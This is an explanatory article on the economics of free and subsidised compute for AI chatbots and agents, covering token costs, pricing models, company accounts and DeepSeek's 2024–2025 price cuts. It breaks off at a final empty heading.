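# Free and subsidised compute as a competitive strategy for AI agent platforms

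## What counts as a free or subsidised compute offer

Free and subsidised compute is computing that an AI company supplies to users of its chatbots and agents for less than it costs to provide. The difference may be covered by the company's investors, revenue from another of its products, an advertiser, a mobile operator or a government. Free chatbots have been common since OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Agents cost more to give away because they use far more computing per request, but companies offer them free too. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in September 2026 with up to 100 million free tokens a week, SiliconANGLE reported. Observers disagree about whether such offers have become a lasting way of competing or are launch promotions that will end once the companies have to show a profit.

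### Tokens, inference and agents

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and developers pay for it at a list price per million tokens. Input tokens, which the model reads, usually cost less than output tokens, which it generates one at a time. Many models also write out reasoning that the user never sees, and those tokens count as output, so a one-line answer can be surprisingly expensive.

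An AI agent platform is a service whose model carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as a browser, a code editor or the user's email account. The cost comes from processing the history of the task so far, which the surrounding software typically sends to the model at each step. If an agent takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the history ends at 60,000 tokens, but the model has read 930,000 in total, because it read the first 2,000 thirty times, the next 2,000 twenty-nine times, and so on. Prompt caching (storing the model's processed form of text it has already read) makes re-reading much cheaper, but not free. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the costs of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it repaired software, and found that cached re-reading was still the largest cost in every phase.

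How much more an agent uses than a chatbot depends heavily on the task. Bai and colleagues set agents to fix real faults in whole code repositories, where a run can use millions of tokens, and found that they used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Anthropic's own data from 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, gave typical figures across its agents of 4 times as many tokens as a chat for single agents and 15 times as many for teams of agents. A company that gives agent use away is exposed to the higher usage Bai and colleagues found, because free users choose the tasks.

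A free agent task can cost far more to serve than a free search. N47's *The economics of Intelligence on Tap* estimates that a Google search cost 0.03 to 0.1 cents to serve by 2022 and brought in about 1.6 cents. On those rough figures, the average search more than covered its cost. The margin was thinner for chat. SemiAnalysis' *The inference cost of search disruption*, an early estimate, put a ChatGPT query at 0.36 cents and calculated that Google's search business would lose money unless a search answered by a language model cost well under half a cent. Meta's standard price for its coding agent, Muse Code, is $1.25 per million input tokens, according to Gizchina's *Meta's Muse Code launches at 20x price cut* (2026), and one substantial task can use a million. That is more than a thousand times N47's upper figure for a search. Accounting for caching and Meta's own margin would shrink the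 gap, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but not close it.

### Kinds of offer

Companies give compute away in six main forms.

- A standing free tier, for which the user pays nothing, within an allowance that resets every day, week or month. Muse has one, below plans at $20 and $100 a month. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) that most people should manage within the free tier and that subscriptions from heavy users help to cover the compute.
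- A flat subscription whose allowance would cost more than the subscription at list prices. The software engineer Sean Goedecke reckons that using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at list prices would cost ten times as much as using it through a subscription.
- One-off credits, a sum that a developer or a startup can spend on a company's models until it runs out.
- A time-limited free model, which costs nothing for some days or weeks, commonly around its launch, and then reverts to its list price.
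- A discount in exchange for data. Gizchina reports that Muse Code has a "contributor" price of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens, against $1.25 and $4.25 for customers who keep their data to themselves.
- Access that a third party pays for, as when a mobile operator bundles an AI subscription with its data plans or a government buys a service for its citizens.

Real offers mix these types. Muse's free tier, for example, lets Meta use people's queries unless they opt out, so it is partly a trade of compute for data.

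The forms differ most in how well the company can predict its costs. A credit caps them, while a flat subscription reaches its maximum cost only if every customer uses the whole allowance, and the company is betting that they won't. Comparisons with list prices therefore exaggerate the subsidy. Suppose a $20 plan allows use worth $200 at list prices, and serving that use costs the company half the list price. A customer who exhausts the allowance costs $100, but the plan breaks even if the average customer uses a fifth of it. Bai and colleagues argue that flat pricing worked for chatbots because typical users consumed a predictable, bounded number of tokens, and that this assumption fails for agents. Even a high price doesn't rule out losses. Fortune's *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive blamed heavy use.

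### Three meanings of "subsidy"

People call an AI price subsidised when it is below marginal cost, when it is below full cost including training, and sometimes when it is merely lower than a rival's. Much of the argument about whether AI is profitable comes from treating these different claims as the same.

Marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more request on capacity that already exists. A company that charges less than this loses money on every request. Marginal cost is little more than electricity if the chips would otherwise stand idle, but if they would be in use, the relevant figure is the opportunity cost, which is what they would have earned in their best other use. The cost of offering Muse for free therefore depends on whether Meta has spare capacity. Gizmodo's *Meta's Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* notes that critics took Meta's interest in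 renting out computing capacity as a sign that it had built too many data centres. If they were right, Muse's free users cost Meta very little until a paying tenant wants the machines.

Outsiders can rarely observe marginal cost, but the prices of open-weight models give a rough indication. Anyone can host such a model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Goedecke puts the going rate for the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 87 cents per million output tokens and thinks this is close to the cost of serving it. For closed models, even company accounts are not enough to determine marginal cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, but the research firm Sacra points out that this spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

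Full cost also includes what the company spends on making the model. Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI made money on inference and would be "a very profitable company" if not for the cost of training (Willison, 2025). Anthropic's 2025 figures follow the same pattern. Epoch AI, a research group working from press reports of near-final projections, puts revenue at $4.5 billion, inference at $2.7 billion and training at $4.1 billion. On those figures, Anthropic had $1.8 billion left after paying for inference, less than half of what it spent on training.

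Analysts disagree about whether to include training in the comparison. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the companies' losses to growth. At a gross margin of 50%, a company could serve customers with half its chips and use the proceeds to pay for research on the other half. It loses money only because it wants perhaps three times as much compute next year and has to do this year's research on that scale. The arithmetic is sound, but a company that stopped training would soon be selling an outdated model, so for now training is more like a running cost than a one-off investment. Free users also make the accounts harder to interpret. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) revised their estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 by removing the compute spent on free users from sales and marketing.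 An analyst who leaves it there can report a healthy margin on inference while the free tier loses money.

A company can charge less than a rival without selling at a loss. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that Meta priced its model Muse Spark 1.1 at a fraction of the $25 to $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic and OpenAI charged for closely competing models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called other labs' pricing "very extreme". Hosts sell DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 87 cents per million output tokens, so the gap between Meta's price and its rivals' may be due as much to the rivals' margins as to any subsidy from Meta.

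Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) shows how easily different meanings of "subsidised" can be confused. It says that a lab effectively loses money on every complex query, but also reports that Anthropic's margin rose from -94% in 2024 to about +40% in 2025. Both can be true only if the losses come from particular customers, such as free users and heavy subscribers, or if only the first statement counts training costs.

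### Pricing concepts

Most of the vocabulary for these offers comes from older industries. Penetration pricing means entering a market at a low price to win customers quickly, planning to raise it later. Axios cites the cheap Uber rides that venture capital once paid for as an example. A loss leader is a product that a shop sells below cost to attract buyers for other things. Freemium means offering a permanently free version and a paid upgrade, with the expectation that most users will never pay.

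A cross-subsidy covers the loss on one product with the profit from another. It suits a company with a large established business, but a startup whose only product is an AI model has to cover its losses with investors' money.

Switching cost is the money, effort or data a user loses by moving to a rival. It is close to zero for a chatbot but may build up with an agent. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) advertises that the agent remembers what matters to a person, and a new agent would have to learn this again. Multi-homing, which means using several competing services at once, limits this build-up. Free tiers encourage multi-homing because users can keep a second or third agent without paying.

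### When a giveaway pays for itself

A giveaway pays if

cost per free user < share who convert × monthly margin from a payer × months a payer stays.

Suppose a free user costs $10 a month for six months, or $60. A user who converts to a paid plan brings in $12 a month, after the cost of serving them, for 24 months, or $288. The offer breaks even when 60/288 of the free users convert, or about 21%. If paying users leave after 12 months, the break-even share doubles to 42%. If they stay for 24 months but serving a free user costs $2 a month instead of $10, the share falls to about 4%. Reducing the cost of serving free users therefore helps as much as persuading more of them to pay, and a company with low costs can afford an offer that would lose money for a competitor.

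The condition makes most offers look better than they are. It should count only the people who pay because of the giveaway, since some would have paid anyway. Cheap plans can also draw customers away from more expensive ones. Axios reports data from Ramp, which tracks business expenses, showing that 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal consumer plans. The margin may also be negative. The people most likely to buy an agent subscription are the ones who use agents most, and if they cost more than they pay, as Altman said of the $200 plan, the offer loses money at any conversion rate. A permanent free tier also has no end date, so the spending doesn't stop after six months.

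Free users who never start paying may still bring in advertising revenue or valuable data, which offsets their monthly cost. Advertising alone probably can't cover the cost of agents. The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimates that ads can pay for chat but not for agentic coding, which he says uses 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

### Five questions for every offer

The same five questions can be put to any giveaway, and the answers tend to fall into one of two patterns.

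| Question | Answer that points to a strategy | Answer that points to a promotion |
|---|---|---|
| What does the company offer? | A standing allowance, or one it keeps renewing | Credits or a free period with a fixed end |
| Who bears the cost? | A payer with a lasting reason to go on, such as a profitable sister product | A launch budget, or chips that happen to be idle |
| What did the company gain? | Users who stay, pay or supply useful data after the terms tighten | Sign-ups that fall away when the offer ends |
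| How did rivals respond? | They matched it or changed their own plans | They carried on as before |
| How long did the offer last? | Long enough to form habits, with any later price rise planned | A few weeks, then back to the list price |

No single row is enough to classify an offer, and duration is the easiest to misread. Penetration pricing only works if it ends, so a short offer may be more calculated than a long one. A company may also end an offer because it has won its customers or because it has run out of chips, and the announcement will look much the same. A long-running offer can stop being a subsidy, because falling costs can let an allowance that lost money at launch cover itself a year later with no change in its terms. Competition law has its own tests for below-cost prices, which vary by jurisdiction. US law requires proof that the company was likely to recoup its losses,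 while EU law does not. The most telling evidence is what users do once they have to pay, but companies publish far less about that than about sign-ups.

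## What it costs to serve an agent

The main costs of serving an agent are chips, the memory attached to them and electricity. Some products also need a rented computer for the agent to work on. The cost of a request depends on how many tokens it uses and how many other requests the same chips are handling at the time.

### From prompt to answer

A chip handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's parameters from high-bandwidth memory, the fast, expensive memory packaged with AI chips. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the financial data company PitchBook, says this is why output costs more than input. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on Claude Opus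 4.8, and OpenAI charges six times as much on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Providers group requests into batches because one fetch of the parameters can serve many users. In an invented example, a server costs $20 an hour and generates 100 tokens a second for a single user, so its output costs about $56 per million tokens. If it serves 64 users at 50 tokens a second each, the cost falls to $1.74 per million, though each user waits twice as long. With only 32 users at that speed, the cost is $3.47. Nobody can work out a supplier's costs from its hardware alone, because they depend just as much on utilisation, the share of capacity that is doing useful work.

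Long contexts make batching harder. The model stores intermediate results for every token of a conversation to avoid recomputing them, and these results occupy the same high-bandwidth memory as the parameters. In a standard design, they grow in proportion to the text, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes as much of this memory as ten conversations of 10,000 tokens, and fewer users fit into a batch. For this reason, Rolfes expects the million-token context of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to be expensive to use at scale.

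Agents also spend time waiting for a web page to load or a test to finish. While they wait, the provider must either hold the stored results of earlier computation in expensive memory or move them to cheaper storage and load them back later. Prompt caching reuses these results, but the provider keeps them only for a while.

A personal agent may also need its own machine. Each of OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, has its own cloud computer, where it carries out tasks using the accounts its user has connected. Adam Fry, the head of ChatGPT's consumer business, described Dots as "on the compute heavy side" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

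Anthropic charges $0.08 per active session-hour, on top of tokens, to host developers' agents on its Claude Managed Agents service, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. At that rate, half an hour of work would add 4 cents, and an agent active around the clock would add about $58 a month. That is nearly three times the price of a $20 subscription, so a company that offers an always-available agent has good reason to suspend the machine whenever the agent has nothing to do.

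### One task, worked through

For most tasks, tokens cost far more than the machine, because the harness (the software that runs the agent's steps) keeps resending the history. Consider a task of 50 steps that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and files. Each step adds 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500 and its tools return 1,500. The model reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 108,000 at the fiftieth. A task with n steps, a starting prompt of s tokens and a further a tokens per step has a total input of

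n × s + a × n(n − 1)/2.

In this example, the input totals 2.95 million tokens (500,000 + 2,450,000) and the output totals 25,000. Only 108,000 of the input tokens are new to the model when it reads them.

*Meta Sparks A Price War* gives Muse Spark 1.1's list prices as $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.15 for cached input and $4.25 for output. At those prices, the task costs $3.79 without caching and $0.67 with it.

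| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, first reading | 108,000 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| Input, re-reading | 2,842,000 | $3.55 | $0.43 |
| Output | 25,000 | $0.11 | $0.11 |
| Total | | $3.79 | $0.67 |

Caching cuts the price by 82%, but re-reading is still the largest item, as Bai and colleagues found for real coding agents. Output has the highest price per token but makes up only 16% of the total.

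The second term of the formula grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so long tasks are disproportionately expensive. Doubling this task to 100 steps roughly triples the cached price, to $2.08. A single answer to the same opening prompt would cost 1.5 cents.

Caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays the same. If the harness changes a line near the top, such as the current time, the model has to process everything after it again, at more than eight times the cached price. The same happens after a pause long enough for the provider to discard the stored results, so when a personal agent waits hours for a reply to an email, the provider often charges the full input price for its next step. The value of a free allowance counted in tokens, such as Muse's, therefore depends heavily on how many of those tokens come from the cache.

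Measured costs are both lower and higher than the one in the example. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Muse Spark 1.1 cost $0.26 per task on its general intelligence index and roughly $1.40 per task on its index of coding agents.

Failed attempts raise the cost of each completed task. An agent that succeeds with probability p, and starts again after each failure, needs 1/p attempts on average, so at a 75% success rate, a task that costs $0.67 per attempt costs $0.89 to complete. Rolfes thinks this formula underestimates the cost of unreliable models, because a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again. Developers pay for the repeated attempts if they are charged by the token, but the supplier pays under a free plan.

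These are all prices, and Meta's own costs may be higher or lower. Rolfes estimates that a frontier model costs $6 to $8 per million output tokens to serve, which would mean that Meta loses money at $4.25. But the estimate is a weak guide to agents. It uses the same $7 midpoint for every model from Muse Spark to Claude Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5's list price is nearly twelve times as high. Hosts sell output from the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 87 cents per million tokens. The estimate also leaves out what customers pay for input. In the worked task, a loss of $2.75 per million output tokens comes to about 7 cents, and customers pay 56 cents for input, so Meta would break even with a margin of about 12% on input.

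### Idle chips and scarce chips

The opportunity cost of a free task can change within a day. If a company's servers are idle overnight, the example task costs it perhaps a few cents of electricity. If the servers are full in the afternoon, the same task displaces $0.67 of paid work, unless the company rents more servers at the short-notice market price.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. A company in that position has to serve an extra free user with its most expensive capacity, so that user costs more than they would at the average price of its chips.

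A shortage of computing capacity can become a surplus within a year or two. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, compare Anthropic to an airline that leases aircraft. Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and starts paying when it arrives, whether or not customers use it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% by value of seven large infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If demand fell short, Anthropic would be paying for idle chips and could give their use away at little extra cost. A generous free tier may therefore result from ordering too much capacity as much as from confidence.

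Signs of both conditions appeared in late 2026. Rolfes estimated in July that manufacturers had already allocated about 98% of the high-bandwidth memory supply. By early December the market for finished servers seemed to be loosening. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) was published alongside news of unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

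Researchers at a company that trains models can usually fill spare chips with experiments, so serving free users on those chips postpones research. That delay is much harder to price than a lost sale or the rental of a server, so managers have a lot of room to call a giveaway cheap.

### How companies are cutting the cost

A better harness saves money without changing the model. If it trims the tool results so that each step of the worked task adds 1,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the price falls from $0.67 to $0.43. If it instead replaces the 50,000 tokens of history with a 5,000-token summary halfway through, the price falls to $0.53, including the cost of writing the summary. Both methods risk discarding something the agent needs later, and a single failed attempt would cancel the saving. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.1 to do some of this work itself by condensing old exchanges and retrieving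 earlier details when it needs them.

In July 2026, OpenAI said it had reduced what its agents spend on tokens, partly by having a model use Codex, its coding agent, to optimise OpenAI's own code, according to *OpenAI gives 100,000 scientists free AI, and shows how* (Constantin, 2026). The same week, it offered 100,000 academic researchers free access to its top model through 2027, starting with 10,000 that summer. Constantin treats the two announcements as one strategy, in which cheaper inference makes the giveaway affordable. That is plausible, but the programme is too small to be much of a test. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August, according to Sacra, and 100,000 researchers are about 0.01% of that. Any saving per task matters far more for what OpenAI can offer its ordinary free users.

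Newer models bring larger savings. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, at about one-seventh that of GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. The figure comes from LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of jobs such as booking classes and ordering groceries. It compares a model from the cheaper Sol line with an earlier flagship, so not all of the sevenfold difference is a gain in efficiency. OpenAI is also routing some of its agents' work to smaller models.

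Hardware improves more slowly. Rolfes estimates that serving costs fall by a factor of two to three with each generation, and argues that Google has the best cost structure of the main suppliers because it runs its models on chips it designs itself. OpenAI unveiled an inference chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026.

A lower cost per token does not guarantee a lower bill. Rolfes notes that cheap tokens encourage longer contexts and more steps. The cost of re-reading magnifies the effect. If every token price halved and users responded by setting tasks twice as long, the worked task would cost $1.04 instead of $0.67.

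### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2 ahead of its stock market listing, describes an AI company's compute spending in unusual detail. The table combines the filing's figures as reported by Sacra, Tully, and Strauss and O'Reilly. First-quarter compute spending is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

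| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |

These ratios set a rough floor for gross margin. Even if Anthropic had spent the whole $9.9 billion on serving customers, it would have kept 42 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue. Costs other than compute could lower that floor. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that more than 40% of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each of them.

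Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher margin in its headline. An 85% margin must leave out most of the compute bill, which was 48% of revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third.

Anthropic's third-quarter loss includes a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Short-term compute did more lasting damage. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes the fall largely to this more expensive capacity.

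Nolan also reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Anthropic does not publish the premium it paid for short-term compute, but if that compute cost 14% more than long-term capacity, the premium on $5.0 billion would also be about $600 million. Scarce chips probably reduced Anthropic's margin more than competition from cheaper rivals did.

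Anthropic has committed to pay about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases over two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra's breakdown, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion before 2031. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so revenue must keep growing just to cover that year's compute from sales. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the commitments to pay off.

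Anthropic's compute costs will become harder to compare from year to year. The company used to buy most of its computing as a cloud service and record the expense as capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accounting rules treat these leases more like investments. A change in reported compute costs may therefore reflect a change in contracts rather than in the cost of serving a user.

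### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI's finances are known mostly through leaks. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) draws on audited documents that the Financial Times independently verified. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, which left an operating loss of about $21 billion. Zitron's figure for the overall loss is higher, at $38.5 billion, because it includes items outside day-to-day operations.

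Losses grew in 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* that the Financial Times put OpenAI's operating loss at $13.5 billion in one quarter, about 24 times Anthropic's. The Information reported that OpenAI would burn $45 billion in cash over the year, roughly 80% above forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Cash burn is the amount by which payments exceed receipts. Unlike an operating loss, it excludes non-cash costs such as share-based pay and includes spending on equipment.

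OpenAI also changed its long-range plans within months. In February 2026 it told investors to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a July presentation raised this to $856 billion but lowered the projected cash burn to $278 billion. The surge reported in December makes the lower cash burn projection look optimistic.

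These totals don't separate out the cost of free users, but a rough calculation gives an idea of how much agents could add. If a billion people each asked a chatbot 20 questions a week, it would cost about $3.7 billion a year at SemiAnalysis' early estimate of 0.36 cents a question. If each of them instead gave an agent one task a week at $0.67, it would cost about $35 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's total spending in 2025. The true figure could be several times lower, because $0.67 is Meta's price and not OpenAI's cost, but it would still be a large expense for any company without another business to fund it.

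### Costs that companies do not publish

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI do not publish what they spend on serving free users, what it costs them to process a million tokens, or how much of their computing capacity is in use. Anthropic's prospectus omits token volumes, revenue per token and cost per token, and does not state how much of the contracted capacity has arrived or is in use, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. Subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, but without usage figures nobody outside the company can tell whether subscribers' payments covered the cost of the compute they used.

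Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to treat AI companies like oil and gas producers, which must report their output, average price and average production cost. Comparing AI companies would also require a common definition of a token, since they do not all divide text the same way. For free offers, the most useful additions would be how many tokens go to users who pay nothing and how heavily the chips that serve them are used. These figures would help investors distinguish a free tier that runs on spare capacity from one that forces the company to rent more.

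## DeepSeek and the price shocks of 2025

### The Chinese price war of May 2024

The first big price war over language models began in China in May 2024. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released an open-weight model, V2, and charged developers about 1 yuan (14 cents) per million tokens. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of a July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, puts that at one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

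Zhipu AI cut the price of an entry-level model five days later. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then priced its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which it called 99% below the industry average, according to Fortune (2024). KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* reports that Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model from 20 yuan to 0.5 on 21 May, and that Baidu made two of its lighter models free four hours later.

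Liang said in the interview that DeepSeek did not subsidise its prices and that V2's price left a small margin above cost. DeepSeek had not expected larger companies to follow, because their costs were much higher. Liang described their cuts as "the familiar subsidy-burning logic of the internet era". By this account, V2 was cheap to run, and the subsidies began with the companies that matched its price. Liang had an obvious interest in saying so, but DeepSeek later published figures that allow a partial check.

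### R1 and the January shock

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) described its performance as on par with OpenAI's o1 and published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. People could also use R1 free on DeepSeek's website and app, while OpenAI still reserved its reasoning models for paying ChatGPT users.

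The table compares R1's list prices per million tokens with those of o1 and DeepSeek's general-purpose models. The prices come from DeepSeek's R1 announcement, an earlier version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page, Willison's notes on the V3 launch and OpenAI's *o1* page.

| Model | Date | Cached input | New input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V2.5 | September 2024 | $0.014 | $0.14 | $0.28 |
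| DeepSeek R1 | from 20 January 2025 | $0.14 | $0.55 | $2.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | from 8 February 2025 | $0.07 | $0.27 | $1.10 |
| OpenAI o1 | January 2025 | $7.50 | $15.00 | $60.00 |

OpenAI charged about 27 times as much for o1 as DeepSeek charged for R1, for both new input and output. A 1,000-token question that produced 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer cost 31.5 cents with o1 and 1.2 cents with R1.

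DeepSeek's general-purpose model became more expensive at the same time. V3 launched in December 2024 at a temporary discount, which ended on 8 February, according to Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a copy of DeepSeek's price notes. A million output tokens then cost nearly four times as much as they had with V2.5. V3 is larger and better, so the two prices are not directly comparable, but developers who wanted DeepSeek's standard chat model paid more after the "price shock" than before it.

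The stock market reacted to R1 on 27 January, a week after its release. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, erasing $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq fell 3.1%, and Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost more than 10%.

The fall in Nvidia's shares is poor evidence that R1's low price alone alarmed investors, who were probably also reacting to how little hardware DeepSeek needed for training. Tom's Hardware summed up the news as the same performance for one-eleventh of the hardware cost. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had calculated that ratio in December for training V3, which took 2.8 million GPU-hours against 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3 405B. If good models needed far fewer chips to train, Nvidia might sell fewer of them, whatever DeepSeek charged for answers.

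### Discounts, a rise and a cut

DeepSeek next cut its off-peak prices. From 26 February it charged 75% less for R1 and 50% less for V3 between 16:30 and 00:30 GMT, according to Reuters' *China's Deepseek cuts off-peak pricing by up to 75%*. Those hours are 00:30 to 08:30 in Beijing, but they cover most of the working day on the US east coast. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025), the discount was meant to reduce spikes in demand, which had surged since January.

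Discounts of 75% on R1 and 50% on V3 cut their output prices from $2.19 and $1.10 per million tokens to about 55 cents for both, and made their input prices nearly equal. R1 and V3 share an architecture, so a token costs about the same to generate on either. R1's higher daytime price seems to have reflected what customers would pay for reasoning, and DeepSeek gave up that premium when its chips were less busy.

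In August DeepSeek replaced both models with V3.1, which can answer with or without reasoning. DeepSeek announced in its release notice that new prices would start and the night discounts would end on 5 September. *Important Update* (2025), a DeepSeek notice to customers, listed the new price for uncached input as $0.56 per million tokens, about the same as R1's price but double V3's.

Later in September DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp and cut its prices by more than 50%. The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* reports cuts of 50 to 75%. DeepSeek attributed the saving to sparse attention. In a standard design, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. With sparse attention, the model compares it with only a limited selection of earlier tokens. V3.2-Exp scored about as well on benchmarks as its predecessor.

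The technical reason is credible, but the cut looks more generous than it was because it followed a price rise in the same month. Halving the input price from $0.56 brought it to $0.28, almost exactly what V3's input had cost in February. For users who didn't need reasoning, the cut mostly reversed September's earlier rise in the input price.

### One day of DeepSeek's accounts

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published the cost of serving all its users for 24 hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have never made a comparable disclosure. DeepSeek's *Day 6* reports that the service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, between noon on 27 February and noon on 28 February. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that cost $87,072.

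Over the same period, the models processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Billing every token at R1's full price would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek reported this as a "cost profit margin" of 545%, meaning that profit would have been 5.45 times cost. Gross margin, which is usually stated as a share of revenue, would have been about 85%.

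DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower than this because V3 was priced lower than R1, the website and app were free, and night-time use was discounted. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) stressed the same caveats. DeepSeek did not publish what share of its traffic was paid, but its figures show how large that share had to be to cover the cost of its chips.

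| All tokens billed at | Revenue for the day | Paying share needed to cover the chips |
|---|---|---|
| R1's daytime prices | $562,000 | 15% |
| V3's daytime prices | $281,000 | 31% |
| Night-time prices | $140,000 | 62% |

The calculation assumes that paying customers used the same mix of cached input, new input and output as everyone else. DeepSeek sold both models at all hours, so its real break-even share was between the extremes. If paying developers accounted for perhaps 40% of tokens and ran most of their work in the daytime, they could have covered the cost of the free app as well as their own use.

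The estimate also leaves out researchers' salaries and the cost of training the models. Late February was unusually busy. Average use was 82% of that day's peak, and a quieter service would have spread the cost of the same machines over fewer tokens. DeepSeek limits this problem by moving servers to research at night. If the rental price were $4 per chip-hour, every share in the table would double, and night-time prices would no longer cover the cost even if everybody paid.

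LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) showed that the performance behind DeepSeek's figures was realistic. The team ran DeepSeek's model on 96 Nvidia H100 chips with open-source software and nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput. They put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's chat price.

That figure is lower than DeepSeek's own. Dividing DeepSeek's total bill for the day by its output gives $0.52 per million tokens. The $0.20 appears to cover only the machines that generate text, running at full speed, since a $16-an-hour server producing 22,300 tokens a second works out at $0.20 per million. DeepSeek's bill also included the cost of reading prompts and of slack periods. Both figures are well below the $1.10 per million that DeepSeek charged for V3's output in the daytime.

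### Efficiency or subsidy

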